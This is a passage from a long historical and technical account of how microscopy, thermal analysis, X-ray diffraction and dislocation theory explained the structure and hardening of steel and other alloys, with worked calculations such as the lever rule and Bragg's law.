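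When he did, he used the specimens he had prepared twenty years earlier. At magnifications of up to 650 times, he found that a part of the steel with a pearly sheen consisted of alternating plates, roughly 1/40,000 to 1/80,000 of an inch thick. The instrument clearly led to this discovery, but its date depended more on Sorby's interests, since the necessary equipment had been on sale for almost the whole interval.

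Sorby supposed that a compound stable at high temperature breaks down on cooling into plates of soft iron and plates of a hard substance containing the carbon. He thought sudden cooling might preserve the compound before it could break down, and so make the steel hard. This was a good guess, but the plates he could see had formed during slow cooling, so they didn't show what the preserved compound was or why it should be hard.

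### Martens, Osmond and the names

Others arrived at the same method independently of Sorby. Adolf Martens, a German engineer, began publishing in 1878. According to the *Metallography* chapter of William Roberts-Austen's *An Introduction to Metallurgy*, Martens started from fractures, blowholes and the general laws of crystallisation in metals, whereas Sorby had concentrated on sections. In France, Floris Osmond and Jean Werth reported in 1885 that dissolving part of the steel left a cellular network. These two or three independent starts suggest that metallography would have appeared at about the same time without Sorby.

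The American metallurgist Henry Marion Howe named the substances Sorby had seen. Ferrite is soft, nearly pure iron. Cementite is the carbide Fe₃C, which is hard and brittle and contains 6.67 percent carbon by weight. Pearlite is the layered mixture of the two.

The proportions follow from simple bookkeeping. On modern figures pearlite contains 0.77 percent carbon, and the ferrite beside it at most about 0.02 percent. Suppose a slowly cooled steel contains 0.40 percent carbon and a fraction f of it is pearlite. The carbon in the two parts must add up to the total:

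0.77f + 0.02(1 − f) = 0.40

f = (0.40 − 0.02)/(0.77 − 0.02) ≈ 0.51.

So the steel is about half pearlite. Metallurgists call this calculation the lever rule because the two fractions balance about the steel's overall composition like weights on a lever. By the same rule, pearlite itself is only about 11 percent cementite.

A microscopist can reverse the calculation and estimate the carbon from the area of the dark patches, but only if nothing else in the steel changes. In *The Microscopy of Steel*, Smart compared a steel for making nuts, which had 0.58 percent carbon and little manganese, to a rail that had 0.60 percent carbon and more manganese. The rail had clearly more pearlite than the tiny difference in carbon could explain. Measuring the spacing of the plates also requires care. According to the University of Cambridge's *Genesis and Development of Pearlite in Steels*, the Russian metallurgist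 Belaiew pointed out that a section that cuts the plates at a slant makes them look further apart than they are.

### Hardened steel in pictures

Quenched steel has fine needles, often crossing in triangles, in place of pearlite. Osmond named this structure martensite, after Martens. Before quenching, the hot steel is austenite, a solid solution in which carbon is dispersed through a high-temperature form of iron, much as salt is in water.

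Austenite rarely survives cooling in ordinary steel, so microscopists normally can't see it at room temperature. To reveal it, the Russian chemist Baykoff heated a polished sample in hydrogen to about 1,000 degrees Celsius, let in a little hydrogen chloride gas to etch the hot surface, then cleared the gas and let the sample cool. The inside of the metal changed as it cooled, but the pattern on the surface remained. Smart repeated the experiment and found the same many-sided grains in steels with 0.64 and 1.25 percent carbon.

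Osmond showed that austenite, the structure of the hot steel, is softer than martensite. According to Sauveur's *The Metallography and Heat Treatment of Iron and Steel* (1916), Osmond took a bar with 1.55 percent carbon at its centre and progressively less towards the outside, quenched it from 1,050 degrees, polished it, and drew a needle across it with even pressure. The needle scratched the low-carbon regions, as expected. It left no mark where the carbon was between 0.70 and 1.20 percent and the steel was all martensite, but it scratched the metal again between 1.30 and 1.55 percent, where some austenite had survived. Preserving the hot state more completely therefore did not always make the steel harder, and hardness came from a change that quenching allowed to begin but not to finish.

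Metallurgists argued even about the colours in the pictures. Martensite usually etched darker than austenite, but Maurer claimed that fresh martensite was the lighter of the two and that the heat of sawing and polishing had altered the dark samples. Benedicks answered that martensite made by cooling austenite in liquid air also came out dark. Sauveur thought this left room for doubt, since nobody had shown that the liquid-air samples were pure martensite.

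### Critical temperatures

The most useful early fact about hardening came from the colour of hot metal and the appearance of broken pieces, not from the microscope. In 1868 the Russian engineer Dmitry Tchernoff showed that steel will not harden, however fast it cools, unless it is first heated to a particular degree of redness, which he called *a*. He also identified a higher point, *b*, above which the grain became coarse. Steel heated to between *a* and *b* stayed fine-grained.

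Hot iron showed other signs of an internal change. In 1873 William Barrett noticed that a cooling iron wire suddenly glows brighter for a moment. A material that changes form as it cools often gives out heat, as water does when it freezes, and this heat delays the fall in temperature. In the 1880s Osmond used such delays to find the temperatures at which the changes occur.

He fixed a thermocouple, a two-metal junction like those in the McGill cylinder, into a piece of steel and let the steel cool slowly from bright red heat in a porcelain tube. The junction's voltage moved a mirror, which sent a spot of light across a scale, and a chronograph recorded how long the spot took to cross each interval. In iron deposited by electricity, which contains almost no carbon, the spot moved steadily until the iron reached 858 degrees, then took 26 seconds to cross an interval that normally took about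 6. In mild steel the cooling paused more than once. In a steel with 1.25 percent carbon the pauses merged into a single one of up to 76 seconds.

For steels with less than 0.35 percent carbon, Osmond listed three arrests, at about 890, 760 and 690 degrees. The middle one coincided with the temperature at which cooling iron becomes magnetic. At the lowest, the dissolved carbon separates as carbide and pearlite forms. 911 Metallurgist's *Steel Hardening by Quenching*, a reprint of an old investigation, connects this arrest with hardness. In tests on steels ranging from very soft to tool steel, the quenched metal changed by far the most sharply when the starting temperature fell below a similar arrest, near 660 degrees. To harden steel, the smith must therefore start the quench before the carbon separates.

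### The iron-carbon diagram

Roberts-Austen collected many such measurements and published a diagram of the freezing points of iron-carbon alloys in 1899. The next year the Dutch chemist Hendrik Bakhuis Roozeboom turned the data into a map of which phases are stable at each temperature and carbon content. He already had a theory for this. In the 1870s the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had derived the phase rule from thermodynamics. At constant pressure it reads

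F = C − P + 1,

where C is the number of independent components, P is the number of phases present together, and F is the number of conditions, such as temperature or composition, that can vary without making a phase disappear.

Steel has two components, iron and carbon, and three phases are present when austenite turns into pearlite: austenite, ferrite and cementite. The phase rule therefore gives F = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. In slow cooling, the change can occur at only one temperature and with one composition of austenite, which explains why pearlite has the same carbon content in soft and hard steels. A steel with less carbon than pearlite first forms ferrite as it cools, so the remaining austenite grows richer in carbon until it reaches the pearlite composition and turns into pearlite.

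Desch's version of the diagram put this point at 0.9 percent carbon and 690 degrees. The modern values are 0.77 percent and about 727 degrees. The diagram also explains the cooling curves. By Desch's figures, a steel with 0.7 percent carbon pauses near 730 degrees and again at 690, and one with 0.9 percent pauses only once.

The microscope helped investigators draw phase diagrams. To find the temperature at which an alloy begins to melt, for instance, they quenched samples from a series of temperatures and looked for metal that had been liquid when quenched. But the explanation came from the phase rule, which Gibbs had worked out before most metallurgists owned a metallurgical microscope.

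Martensite does not appear on the diagram, because the diagram shows only stable states and martensite forms when steel has no time to reach one. The best theory available in 1900 therefore explained soft steel well but explained very little about hardened steel.

### Carbon or a hard form of iron

Osmond thought that the iron itself became hard. Some elements exist in more than one form, as carbon does in graphite and diamond, and he took each arrest in pure iron as a sign that the iron was changing form. He came to distinguish three forms: alpha iron, stable below 760 degrees; beta iron, stable between 760 and about 890; and gamma iron, stable above that. He argued that beta iron was hard and normally turned into soft alpha iron on cooling, but that the carbon in steel slowed this change enough for quenching to trap the beta form.

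He had good evidence that iron changes form. The arrest at 858 degrees appeared in iron with almost no carbon, so carbon could not have caused it. *An Introduction to Metallurgy* reports that some rapidly cooled steel was perfectly soft even though analysis found its carbon in the "hardening" condition. Walter Rosenhain and J. C. W. Humfrey stretched strips of hot iron in a vacuum and found that gamma iron was much softer than beta iron.

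The opposing school, led by John Oliver Arnold and Robert Hadfield in Sheffield, attributed the hardening to carbon. Pure iron does not become hard when quenched, and martensite gets harder as its carbon content rises. Chemists could also show that much of the carbon in hardened steel was in a different state from the carbon in slowly cooled steel. Arnold proposed that hardened steel contained a special carbide, Fe₂₄C. This formula corresponds to 0.89 percent carbon, the same proportion that metallurgists then assigned to pearlite, but Sauveur found no experimental support for the compound.

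The carbon theory and Osmond's theory both predict that pure iron won't harden. In Osmond's theory, this is because nothing holds the iron in its beta form without carbon. Both theories fitted the main facts. The obvious way to decide between them was to measure the hardness of carbon-free beta iron at room temperature, but nobody could make any.

Other evidence went against the beta iron theory. Steel with 12 percent or more of manganese showed no arrest, was hard to machine however it cooled, and was not magnetic. Since red-hot iron is not magnetic either, *An Introduction to Metallurgy* presents this as a sign that manganese preserves beta iron. But by Sauveur's time metallurgists had recognised the same steel as austenite, which is gamma iron, and a needle scratched it easily. Martensite, unlike beta iron, is magnetic, so Osmond's supporters had to add that it also contained a good deal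 of alpha iron. The change from beta to alpha also involved hardly any change in volume, and both forms crystallised in cubes.

Henry Le Chatelier, a French chemist, denied that beta iron existed as a separate form. He thought martensite was alpha iron hardened by dissolved carbon. Sauveur preferred Osmond's view, partly by elimination, since gamma iron was too soft and alpha iron does not absorb carbon. The second reason was weak because it applies to alpha iron that has had time to settle, and quenching does not give it time. X-ray diffraction later showed that Le Chatelier was closer to the truth. The arrest at 760 degrees was real, but it marks a change in magnetism. Laughlin (2018) argues for putting beta iron back on the diagram as the name of the non-magnetic state, without reviving the claim that it hardens steel.

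### Where the microscope stopped

By 1915 metallurgists could infer a steel's history from its structure with some confidence, without needing a theory of why martensite is hard. Smart's account of tempering, the reheating of hardened steel to make it less brittle, is typical. At about 450 degrees martensite turns into a constituent that etches almost black, at 550 into a tougher one with no visible detail, and at about 650 into ferrite and pearlite. Smart also found a bayonet on the scrap heap of an Australian ironworks, concluded from its coarse structure that it had probably been overheated, and judged that quenching and reheating would have saved it.

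Researchers were no closer to explaining why steel hardens. Sauveur listed rival accounts of martensite, all consistent with the needles seen under the microscope. Osmond thought the needles were mostly beta iron, Le Chatelier thought they were alpha iron with dissolved carbon, and Edwards and Carpenter thought they were austenite that had buckled into mirror-image crystals under pressure. McCance thought they were alpha iron whose small crystal units had not had time to line up. Sauveur told an engineering congress in September 1915 that existing methods seemed to have yielded all they could, and that "new avenues of approach must be found".

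These accounts differed mainly over how the atoms were arranged, which metallurgists did not count as part of their subject. In 1921 the Bureau of Standards still defined the "structure" of a metal as what an ordinary microscope could reveal. Sorby's finest plates were already about as thin as a wavelength of visible light. Neighbouring atoms in iron are about a quarter of a millionth of a millimetre apart, roughly a thousand times too close for any light microscope to separate.

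## X-ray diffraction and the atomic structure of metals

A wave can reveal the arrangement of atoms only if its wavelength is about as short as the distance between them. At the start of 1912, physicists did not know whether X-rays had a short enough wavelength, or even whether they were waves. William Henry Bragg, in England, thought they were particles, while Arnold Sommerfeld, a theoretical physicist in Munich, thought they were brief electromagnetic pulses. Sommerfeld used the way X-rays spread after passing through a narrow slit to estimate that each pulse was about one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) wide.

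### Laue's mistaken idea

Sommerfeld's student Paul Ewald was calculating how light travels through a crystal. The International Union of Crystallography's *Laue's Discovery of X-ray Diffraction by Crystals* describes his model as tiny oscillators at the points of a lattice, a pattern that repeats regularly in three dimensions. Ewald wanted to know whether the lattice alone could explain why many crystals refract light differently in different directions. Nobody had yet worked out the structure of any real crystal.

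Early in 1912 Max Laue, a lecturer in Sommerfeld's group, asked Ewald how far apart the oscillators were. Ewald put the distance at perhaps 1/500 or 1/1,000 of the wavelength of visible light, or about 5 to 10 ångströms. A grating splits light into separate beams when its lines are not much further apart than the wavelength, so Laue thought a crystal might do the same to X-rays.

Laue's reasoning also contained a mistake, as *Disputed discovery* (2012) explains. He expected the X-rays to make the crystal's atoms emit X-rays of their own, which would form the pattern. But atoms that emit independently produce waves that are randomly out of step, and these form no stable pattern. Sommerfeld was reluctant to allow the experiment, partly because he had hired Walter Friedrich to do a different one.

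Friedrich and Paul Knipping eventually got permission. The note announcing their discovery, quoted in *Max von Laue and the discovery of X‐ray diffraction in 1912* (Eckert, 2012), dates the work from 21 April. They chose copper sulphate because they expected copper atoms to emit strongly. By Friedrich's later account, they first set the photographic plates parallel to the beam, to catch the crystal's own rays and avoid the direct ones, and recorded very little. They saw distinct spots only when they put a plate behind the crystal. Laue, however, recalled that the spots had appeared from the outset. They then tried a half-millimetre slice of zinc sulphide, a much more symmetrical crystal, and the spots had the same symmetry as the crystal, according to Europhysics News.

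That autumn the English physicist Henry Moseley told his mother that the men responsible "entirely failed to understand what it meant". By September 1913 it was clear that the crystal scatters the incoming beam itself, and that it selects the wavelengths in each spot from the mixture in that beam.

Theory came before observation in this discovery. Laue predicted that a crystal would diffract X-rays, and the plates then showed it. Equipment alone had not been enough, since Röntgen, who discovered X-rays, had sent them through crystals cut in different directions by 1897 and noticed no effect. But the theory that prompted the experiment was wrong about the source of the pattern, and Friedrich and Knipping would probably have missed the pattern if they had kept their plates where the theory suggested.

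### Bragg's law

William Henry Bragg's son, William Lawrence, found a simpler way to interpret the diffraction spots and presented it at Cambridge on 11 November 1912. He treated the crystal as a stack of flat sheets of atoms, each reflecting a little of the beam like a mirror.

Let d be the distance between neighbouring sheets and θ the angle between the ray and the sheets. A ray that reflects from the second sheet travels d sin θ further on the way in than a ray that reflects from the first, and d sin θ further on the way out. The two reflections reinforce each other only if the extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ:

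nλ = 2d sin θ.

This condition, called Bragg's law, is strict because small mismatches add up. If the reflection from each sheet is out of step with the one above by 1 percent of a wavelength, the reflection from the fifty-first sheet is half a wavelength out of step with the first, and the two cancel. A crystal with thousands of sheets therefore reflects only at sharply defined angles. The ray arrives and leaves at the same angle θ to the sheets, so its direction changes by 2θ, which is the angle an experimenter measures.

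Bragg checked the idea with a thin slip of mica. When he turned the mica, the reflected spot moved as it would from a mirror. The spot appeared after a few minutes' exposure, whereas the Munich experiment had needed many hours.

### The powder method

Metals were harder to study than mica because the grains in a piece of metal usually point in all directions. The powder method makes use of this. For each spacing d between sheets of atoms, some of the millions of grains have their sheets at the angle θ to the beam needed for reflection. Together these grains reflect a cone of rays at an angle 2θ to the beam. A strip of film around the sample records each cone as a line, and each line gives one value of d.

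Peter Debye and Paul Scherrer discovered the powder method by accident in Göttingen. Scherrer recalls in *Personal Reminiscences* that they hoped to confirm that electrons circle the nucleus at fixed distances from each other, which should have produced broad light and dark bands. Paper and charcoal gave no bands. Then a fine powder of lithium fluoride gave lines much too sharp to come from the few electrons in one atom, and they soon recognised them as reflections from tiny crystals. The discovery came from the instrument, in a field where theory usually came first. The method was also good at identifying substances. For example, it showed that some well-known flakes of "graphite" from a Munich mineral collection were molybdenum trioxide.

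Iron shows how the calculation goes. Its atoms form a body-centred cubic lattice, with one atom at each corner of a cube and one in the middle. The edge of the cube is 2.87 ångströms. The most widely spaced sheets that reflect run diagonally through the cube and are 2.87/√2 = 2.03 ångströms apart. An X-ray tube with a copper target gives a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, so for n = 1

sin θ = 1.54/(2 × 2.03) = 0.379,

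which makes θ about 22.3 degrees. The first line should therefore appear about 45 degrees from the direct beam.

The sheets parallel to the faces of the cube are further apart, at 2.87 ångströms. They give no line near 31 degrees, where that spacing would otherwise produce one, because the atoms in the middle of the cubes form extra sheets halfway between. The reflections from these extra sheets are half a wavelength out of step with the others and cancel them.

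### From lines to a structure

This calculation predicted the lines from a known structure, but an investigator has to work out an unknown structure from the lines. Albert Hull, a physicist at General Electric in Schenectady, invented the powder method independently of Debye and Scherrer. In his *Autobiography* he recalls that William Henry Bragg said on a visit that he had tried and failed to find the structure of iron. Hull took this as a challenge. He soon obtained good patterns from iron filings and gave them to an assistant to compare with the three types of cubic lattice, but she reported that none fitted.

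Months later Hull measured a single crystal of iron containing 3.5 percent silicon and found that it was body-centred cubic. He began to doubt the earlier result, redid the sums while cycling home for lunch, and found that the old powder patterns, which were sound but had been misinterpreted, fitted a body-centred lattice perfectly.

The same diffraction lines can fit more than one crystal structure. With copper radiation, iron gives six lines whose sin²θ values are in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5:6. A simple cubic lattice, with atoms only at the corners of a cube 2.03 ångströms wide, would give six lines at the same angles. One way to decide between the structures is to compare their densities with that of real iron. The simple lattice would give iron a density of 11.1 grams per cubic centimetre, and the body-centred lattice 7.85. Real iron has a density of about 7.87.

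The film records only the intensity of each reflection, not its phase, which is the position of the wave's crests relative to those of other waves. If investigators had both, they could add the waves together mathematically and calculate where the atoms are, much as a lens combines light into an image. Without the phases, they have to guess an arrangement of atoms, calculate the intensities it would give, and compare them with the film.

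More than one guess can fit. Take a one-dimensional crystal of identical atoms, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be their positions as fractions of the distance after which the pattern repeats. The intensity of the hth reflection is proportional to

(Σ cos 2πhxⱼ)² + (Σ sin 2πhxⱼ)².

The diffraction pattern depends only on the differences between atomic positions, so two arrangements with the same set of separations give the same pattern. Suppose the repeating unit has eight equally spaced places, numbered 0 to 7. Atoms at 0, 1, 3 and 4 have separations of 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, counting the shorter way round. Atoms at 0, 1, 2 and 5 form a different arrangement but have the same separations, so even better film could not distinguish the two.

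In practice, chemistry, density and symmetry rule out most wrong guesses about a crystal's structure, and simple structures such as iron's are quite secure. Complicated structures were much harder to determine. Scherrer worked hard on boron but never found its lattice.

### What the X-rays showed about hardened steel

The Swedish metallurgist Arne Westgren read the Braggs' book on X-rays and crystals on a train in January 1918, on his way to a job at a ball-bearing company. He realized that the powder method could be used on steel. In his *Personal Recollections* he describes his first films, made in Lund with a copper target, as so dark that the lines were hard to make out. X-rays from copper make iron atoms emit their own X-rays, the effect Laue had been counting on, and this emission fogs the film. An iron target gave better results.

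Westgren wanted to photograph hot iron because this was the only way to examine beta iron, the form that Osmond had held responsible for the hardness of steel. He and Axel Lindh built a camera around an electrically heated iron wire. They reported in *Crystal Structure of Iron and Steel* (1921) that the atoms form the same body-centred lattice at 800 to 830 degrees Celsius, in the beta range, as at room temperature. At 1,000 degrees the atoms form a face-centred cubic lattice, with an atom in the middle of each face of the cube and none at its centre. Westgren and Phragmén repeated the test at 800, 1,100 and 1,425 degrees and reported in *X-Ray Studies on the Crystal Structure of Steel* (1922) that the iron returned to the body-centred lattice near its melting point.

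Westgren and Lindh concluded that beta iron was not a separate form of iron, partly because they defined a separate form as one with a separate crystal structure. X-rays scatter from electrons and are almost unaffected by magnetism, so the photographs could not have shown the magnetic change that occurs near 770 degrees. The photographs did not measure hardness either, but Osmond's theory required beta iron to be much harder than ordinary iron, and it was now difficult to see why it would be. Metallurgists gave up the theory slowly, and one textbook still had beta iron on its phase diagram in 1930.

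The theory became unnecessary once people knew the structure of martensite, the needle-like constituent of hardened steel. Westgren and Phragmén found that it had ordinary iron's lattice, apparently altered a little by carbon, but its crystals were so small that the evidence was poor. Small crystals have too few sheets of atoms for Bragg's condition to be strict, so their diffraction lines are broad. One hardened steel with 0.80 percent carbon looked almost as if it had no crystals.

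Later photographs separated lines that had run together and showed that the cube in martensite is stretched along one edge, which makes the lattice tetragonal. In steel with about 1 percent carbon, the long edge is roughly 4.6 percent longer than the other two. Öhman (1931), in *X-Ray Investigation on the Crystal Structure of Hardened Steel*, found that the stretch grows with the carbon content, as expected if the carbon causes it. Kurdyumov (1929), in *X-Ray Investigation of the Structure of Tempered Carbon Steel*, had already shown that heating a 1.44 percent carbon steel to between 100 and 150 degrees destroys the tetragonal form, and linked this to the first change in the steel's properties on tempering.

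Martensite is body-centred iron holding more carbon than it can normally dissolve. Carbon fits into gaps in the face-centred lattice of hot steel. When quenching turns that lattice into a body-centred one, the carbon has no time to leave, and the gaps it occupies all lie along the same direction. Öhman identified the lattice correctly but misplaced the carbon, thinking that pairs of carbon atoms probably replaced single iron atoms. Iron atoms scatter X-rays far more strongly than carbon atoms, so the pattern on the film comes mostly from the iron, and an error of this kind is to be expected.

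Le Chatelier had proposed the main result before the X-ray measurements, but the stretch in the cubic lattice was discovered through diffraction. Neither result fully explained hardness, since someone still had to show why a stretched lattice resists bending. Some disagreement remains about whether the lattice is stretched in steels with little carbon, because strain in the metal broadens the diffraction lines so much that a small stretch is hard to tell from none.

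### Counting electrons in brass

X-rays also helped to establish a regularity that neither microscopes nor chemical formulas had revealed. When metals mix, they often form phases whose compositions look arbitrary. Copper and zinc form one with the approximate formula Cu₅Zn₈, known as gamma-brass, and copper and aluminium form another near Cu₉Al₄. Westgren and his American student Eric Jette noticed that the atoms in a copper-aluminium phase were arranged like those in gamma-brass. In 1926 A. J. Bradley carried X-ray photographs of gamma-brass and similar phases from Stockholm to Manchester, and he later worked out the positions of the 52 atoms in the repeating cube. Westgren called this a breakthrough because it proved that such complicated structures could be solved.

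The British metallurgist William Hume-Rothery proposed in 1926 that the structure of such alloys depends on the average number of outer electrons per atom. Copper contributes one, zinc two and aluminium three. This gives

Cu₅Zn₈: (5 × 1 + 8 × 2)/13 = 21/13

Cu₉Al₄: (9 × 1 + 4 × 3)/13 = 21/13.

Similarly, CuZn and Cu₃Al both have 3/2 electrons per atom, and both can form body-centred cubic lattices. The rule fitted many alloys of copper, silver and gold, but it did not explain why these ratios mattered.

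Nevill Mott and Harry Jones offered an explanation in 1936, using quantum theory. Electrons in a metal behave as waves, so Bragg's law applies to them too. An electron heading straight at a set of sheets has θ = 90 degrees, and the sheets reflect it when its wavelength is 2d. The lattice lowers the energy of electrons with wavelengths just longer than 2d and raises the energy of those with wavelengths just shorter. Since only two electrons can share a state, adding electrons to a metal forces them into states of ever shorter wavelength. A structure is therefore most favourable when its electrons fill the states down to a wavelength of about 2d and few have to occupy states of shorter wavelength.

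States with wavelengths of at least λ can hold 8π/(3λ³) freely moving electrons per unit volume. In a body-centred cube of edge a, the sheets are a/√2 apart, so λ is twice that, √2a, and the number is 2.96/a³. The cube contains two atoms, so there are 1.48 electrons per atom, close to Hume-Rothery's 3/2. In gamma-brass the important sheets are a/√18 apart, and the same calculation gives 1.54 electrons per atom, compared with the observed 21/13, or 1.62.

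These results are impressive for so simple a model, though Mott and Jones admitted that nobody had yet done a precise calculation. *A Band-Structure View of the Hume-Rothery Electron Phases* later calculated the electrons' energies in detail for copper and zinc, used them to test the models of Mott and Jones, and accounted for the stability of gamma-brass. Mizutani and Sato (2017), in *The Physics of the Hume-Rothery Electron Concentration Rule*, list alloys that have the gamma-brass structure but quite different electron counts, such as 1.00 per atom in a silver-lithium alloy and about 2.1 in an aluminium-vanadium alloy. In each of them, the shortest electron wavelengths still roughly match some set of sheets, but not the same set as in brass. So the ratio 21/13 is not a general law, but Mott and Jones's explanation for it seems to apply more widely.

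This is a clear case of a rule found before its explanation, since the theory came ten years after the formula. X-rays showed that chemically different alloys shared a structure, and this needed explaining. In the late 1980s, researchers used the rule to look for new quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats.

### Particles too small to see

Between 1903 and 1911 the German metallurgist Alfred Wilm discovered by accident that an aluminium alloy containing copper and magnesium could continue to harden at room temperature after he had heated and quenched it. The alloy went on sale as Duralumin. Nobody could explain the hardening, and the metal looked the same under the microscope before and after it hardened.

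Paul Merica and two colleagues at the US Bureau of Standards found that hot aluminium dissolves more of the compound CuAl₂ than cold aluminium does. In 1919 they proposed that quenching traps the excess in solution. They suggested that it slowly separates out at room temperature as particles too fine to see, which harden the metal by an amount that depends on their size.

The theory predicted that any alloy in which one metal dissolves less of another as it cools might harden in the same way, and a phase diagram shows which alloys those are. According to Coriell's *Precipitation Hardening of Metal Alloys*, people had found only one other alloy that hardened this way in the 15 years before the proposal, and had not published the finding. By 1932 Merica could list more than a hundred such combinations, based on fourteen metals. Some metallurgists remained sceptical because the particles grew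 large enough to see only long after the hardening had begun.

The French physicist André Guinier found the missing evidence in 1938. He had built a camera to study the faint scattering between the usual diffraction spots. It used X-rays of a single wavelength and removed most of the stray background. Two metallurgists, Jean Calvet and Pierre Jacquet, gave him samples of an aluminium-copper alloy that had hardened at room temperature. Guinier writes in *Personal Reminiscences* that he saw the normal spots of aluminium and also faint streaks that no ordinary crystal lattice could produce.

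The streaks made sense if copper atoms had gathered into flakes about one atom thick, parallel to the faces of the aluminium cube. A thick crystal reflects at sharp angles because the waves scattered by its many sheets of atoms reinforce one another only at those angles. A flake has only one sheet, so it scatters over a range of angles in the direction perpendicular to itself, and a spot becomes a streak. Further study showed that the flakes also distort the aluminium on either side. George Preston, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently published the same observations and much the same interpretation, and metallurgists now call the flakes Guinier-Preston zones. Electron microscopes later imaged them directly.

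Merica's theory of age hardening came 19 years before the X-ray photographs and had already led to dozens of new alloys. Merica had expected particles of CuAl₂, but the photographs showed that the copper first collects in thin flakes that are still part of the aluminium crystal. Guinier was not trying to test the theory, and by his own account he knew nothing about age hardening until his friends described it. Preston had spent years studying alloys with X-rays, so the discovery would have come at almost the same time without Guinier.

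Guinier was lucky in his material. The samples had such large grains that his beam struck only three or four, which kept the streaks distinct. The flakes were flat, which concentrated the scattering enough to record. He thought he would have seen nothing with many other alloys. A cubic millimetre of iron contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, and a diffraction pattern mostly records the arrangement they have in common. It reveals irregularities only if they are numerous or affect many atoms. By the 1930s some theorists thought the strength of metals depended on dislocations, line defects that are rare and disturb few atoms. Like many others, Guinier looked for them with X-rays, but he did not find any.

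## Dislocations, a theory that came before the images

In 1926 the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel estimated how much stress should make one sheet of atoms in a perfect crystal slide over the next. Suppose the sheets are a distance a apart and the atoms in each row are also a apart. A sideways push moves the upper sheet by a distance x. The atoms resist at first. At x = a/2 each upper atom sits midway between two lower ones and the forces on it balance, and beyond that point they pull it forward into the next resting place. The simplest curve with this shape is

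τ = τₘ sin(2πx/a),

where τ is the shear stress, the sideways force per unit area, and τₘ is its maximum. For very small shifts the sine nearly equals its angle, so τ ≈ 2πτₘx/a. But the stress for very small shifts is also Gx/a, where G is the shear modulus, the metal's measured stiffness against this kind of distortion. Equating the two gives

τₘ = G/2π.

Copper has a shear modulus of about 48 gigapascals, so a perfect copper crystal should withstand a shear stress of about 7.6 gigapascals, or 75,000 atmospheres, before slipping. Copper crystals more than 99.9 percent pure began to slip at about 0.98 megapascals, nearly 8,000 times less, according to values that Schmid and Boas collected in the 1930s in *Plasticity and Strength of Metal Crystals*.

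The sine curve was only a guess, but better curves still predict far too high a strength. Davoudi, in *Eighty Years of Dislocation Theory and Work Hardening*, puts the refined estimates at about G/30, which for copper is some 1,600 times the measured strength.

### What people knew about slip

In 1899 James Ewing and Walter Rosenhain looked at strained metal under a light microscope and saw fine parallel lines on its surface. These slip lines are steps left where one part of a crystal has slid over another, like cards in a deck. Kelly (2012), in *Lawrence Bragg's interest in the deformation of metals*, notes that they resemble lines seen on rock salt in 1867 and are at least a micrometre, or thousands of atoms, apart. The microscope therefore showed that crystals slip along planes, but not how one sheet of atoms gets past the next. If anything, the lines suggested that whole planes slide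 at once, as Frenkel assumed.

Tests on single crystals added a regularity. A magnesium crystal pulled in its strongest direction withstands forty times the stress it withstands in its weakest. Schmid and Boas explained the difference by geometry. If the pull σ makes an angle χ with the slip plane and λ with the slip direction, the stress along the plane in that direction is

S = σ sin χ cos λ.

Substantial slip begins when S reaches a value that is fixed for each metal. The stress pressing the planes together or pulling them apart made no difference, even when it varied 2,500-fold. So the weakness was a low resistance to sliding, and it was the same in crystal after crystal.

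### Moving a line instead of a plane

In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor in England and the Hungarians Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi proposed that the planes do not slide all at once. Their idea depends on a defect now called an edge dislocation. The upper half of the crystal contains one more vertical sheet of atoms than the lower half, so the extra sheet ends inside the crystal. The dislocation is the line along the sheet's lower edge.

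A small sideways push shifts the atoms near this line by a fraction of a spacing. The extra sheet joins up with the lower half of the neighbouring sheet, whose upper half becomes the extra one. The defect has moved a full spacing, though no atom has moved more than a fraction of one. When the defect has crossed the crystal, everything above its path has shifted by one atomic spacing. A thousand crossings on the same plane of a copper crystal make a step about a quarter of a micrometre high, which is visible under a light microscope. Lawrence Bragg compared the process to moving a heavy carpet by making a ruck in it and pushing the ruck across.

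Sliding a whole plane of atoms requires them all to pass the difficult midway position together. Around a dislocation, the atoms are already out of place. The crystal pulls some of them forward and others back, and these forces nearly cancel. *The Dislocation Basis of Yield and Creep* (Roylance, 2001) points out that this seems at first to imply that metals have no strength, since a perfectly balanced dislocation would move under almost no stress. Rudolf Peierls, whom Orowan had interested in the problem, calculated the remaining resistance in 1940. This resistance is very small where the distortion spreads over many atoms, as in copper, larger in iron, and larger still in ceramics, where the distortion is narrow.

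Dislocations had closer to two independent inventors than the three listed in Kiel University's *Heroes of Dislocation Science*. Nabarro and Argon write in *Egon Orowan* that Orowan and Polanyi had discussed the idea several times. Polanyi had for years called the defect a "vernier", after the measuring scale on which ten divisions sit opposite nine. Orowan suggested a joint paper, but Polanyi told him the idea was Orowan's to publish, and they agreed to publish separate papers side by side. Taylor knew nothing of this and had submitted his own paper several weeks earlier. Orowan had not heard of Taylor when Taylor sent him the proofs, and he replied that the theory was all wrong.

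There were earlier hints. Koehler and Seitz (1954), in *The Nature Of Dislocations In Ideal Single Crystals*, trace the theory to 1928, when Ludwig Prandtl suggested that a moving crystal defect might explain why vibrations in metals die away. Part of the mathematics was older still. In 1907 the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had calculated the stresses in an elastic ring that somebody cuts, shifts along the cut and joins again. He wasn't thinking about atoms, but his results describe the material around a dislocation. If the shift b runs parallel to the line, the shear strain at a distance r from it is

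γ = b/2πr.

This parallel kind is called a screw dislocation because it turns a stack of atomic sheets into one continuous spiral ramp. The Dutch physicist Jan Burgers usually gets the credit for describing it in 1939, though a 1934 drawing by Orowan already shows a slipped area whose boundary includes one.

### Why bending a metal hardens it

The theory also had to explain why a metal that has already deformed resists deforming further. Dislocations make a metal soft, but enough of them can harden it by obstructing each other's movement. The strain around a dislocation falls off only as 1/r, so dislocations affect each other over long distances, attracting if their signs are opposite and repelling if they are the same. When one cuts through another, it can also leave a kink outside the slip plane that pins the line.

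A dislocation pinned at points a distance L apart bows out between them under stress, and forcing it through takes a stress of roughly Gb/L. If ρ dislocations cross each unit of area, the typical distance between them is 1/√ρ. The stress needed for slip is then

τ = τ₀ + AGb√ρ,

where τ₀ is the stress needed without the obstacles and A is a number that experiments put between 0.3 and 0.6. In copper b is 2.56 ångströms. Taking A as 0.5, a million dislocations per square centimetre add about 0.6 megapascals, and ten billion add about 60.

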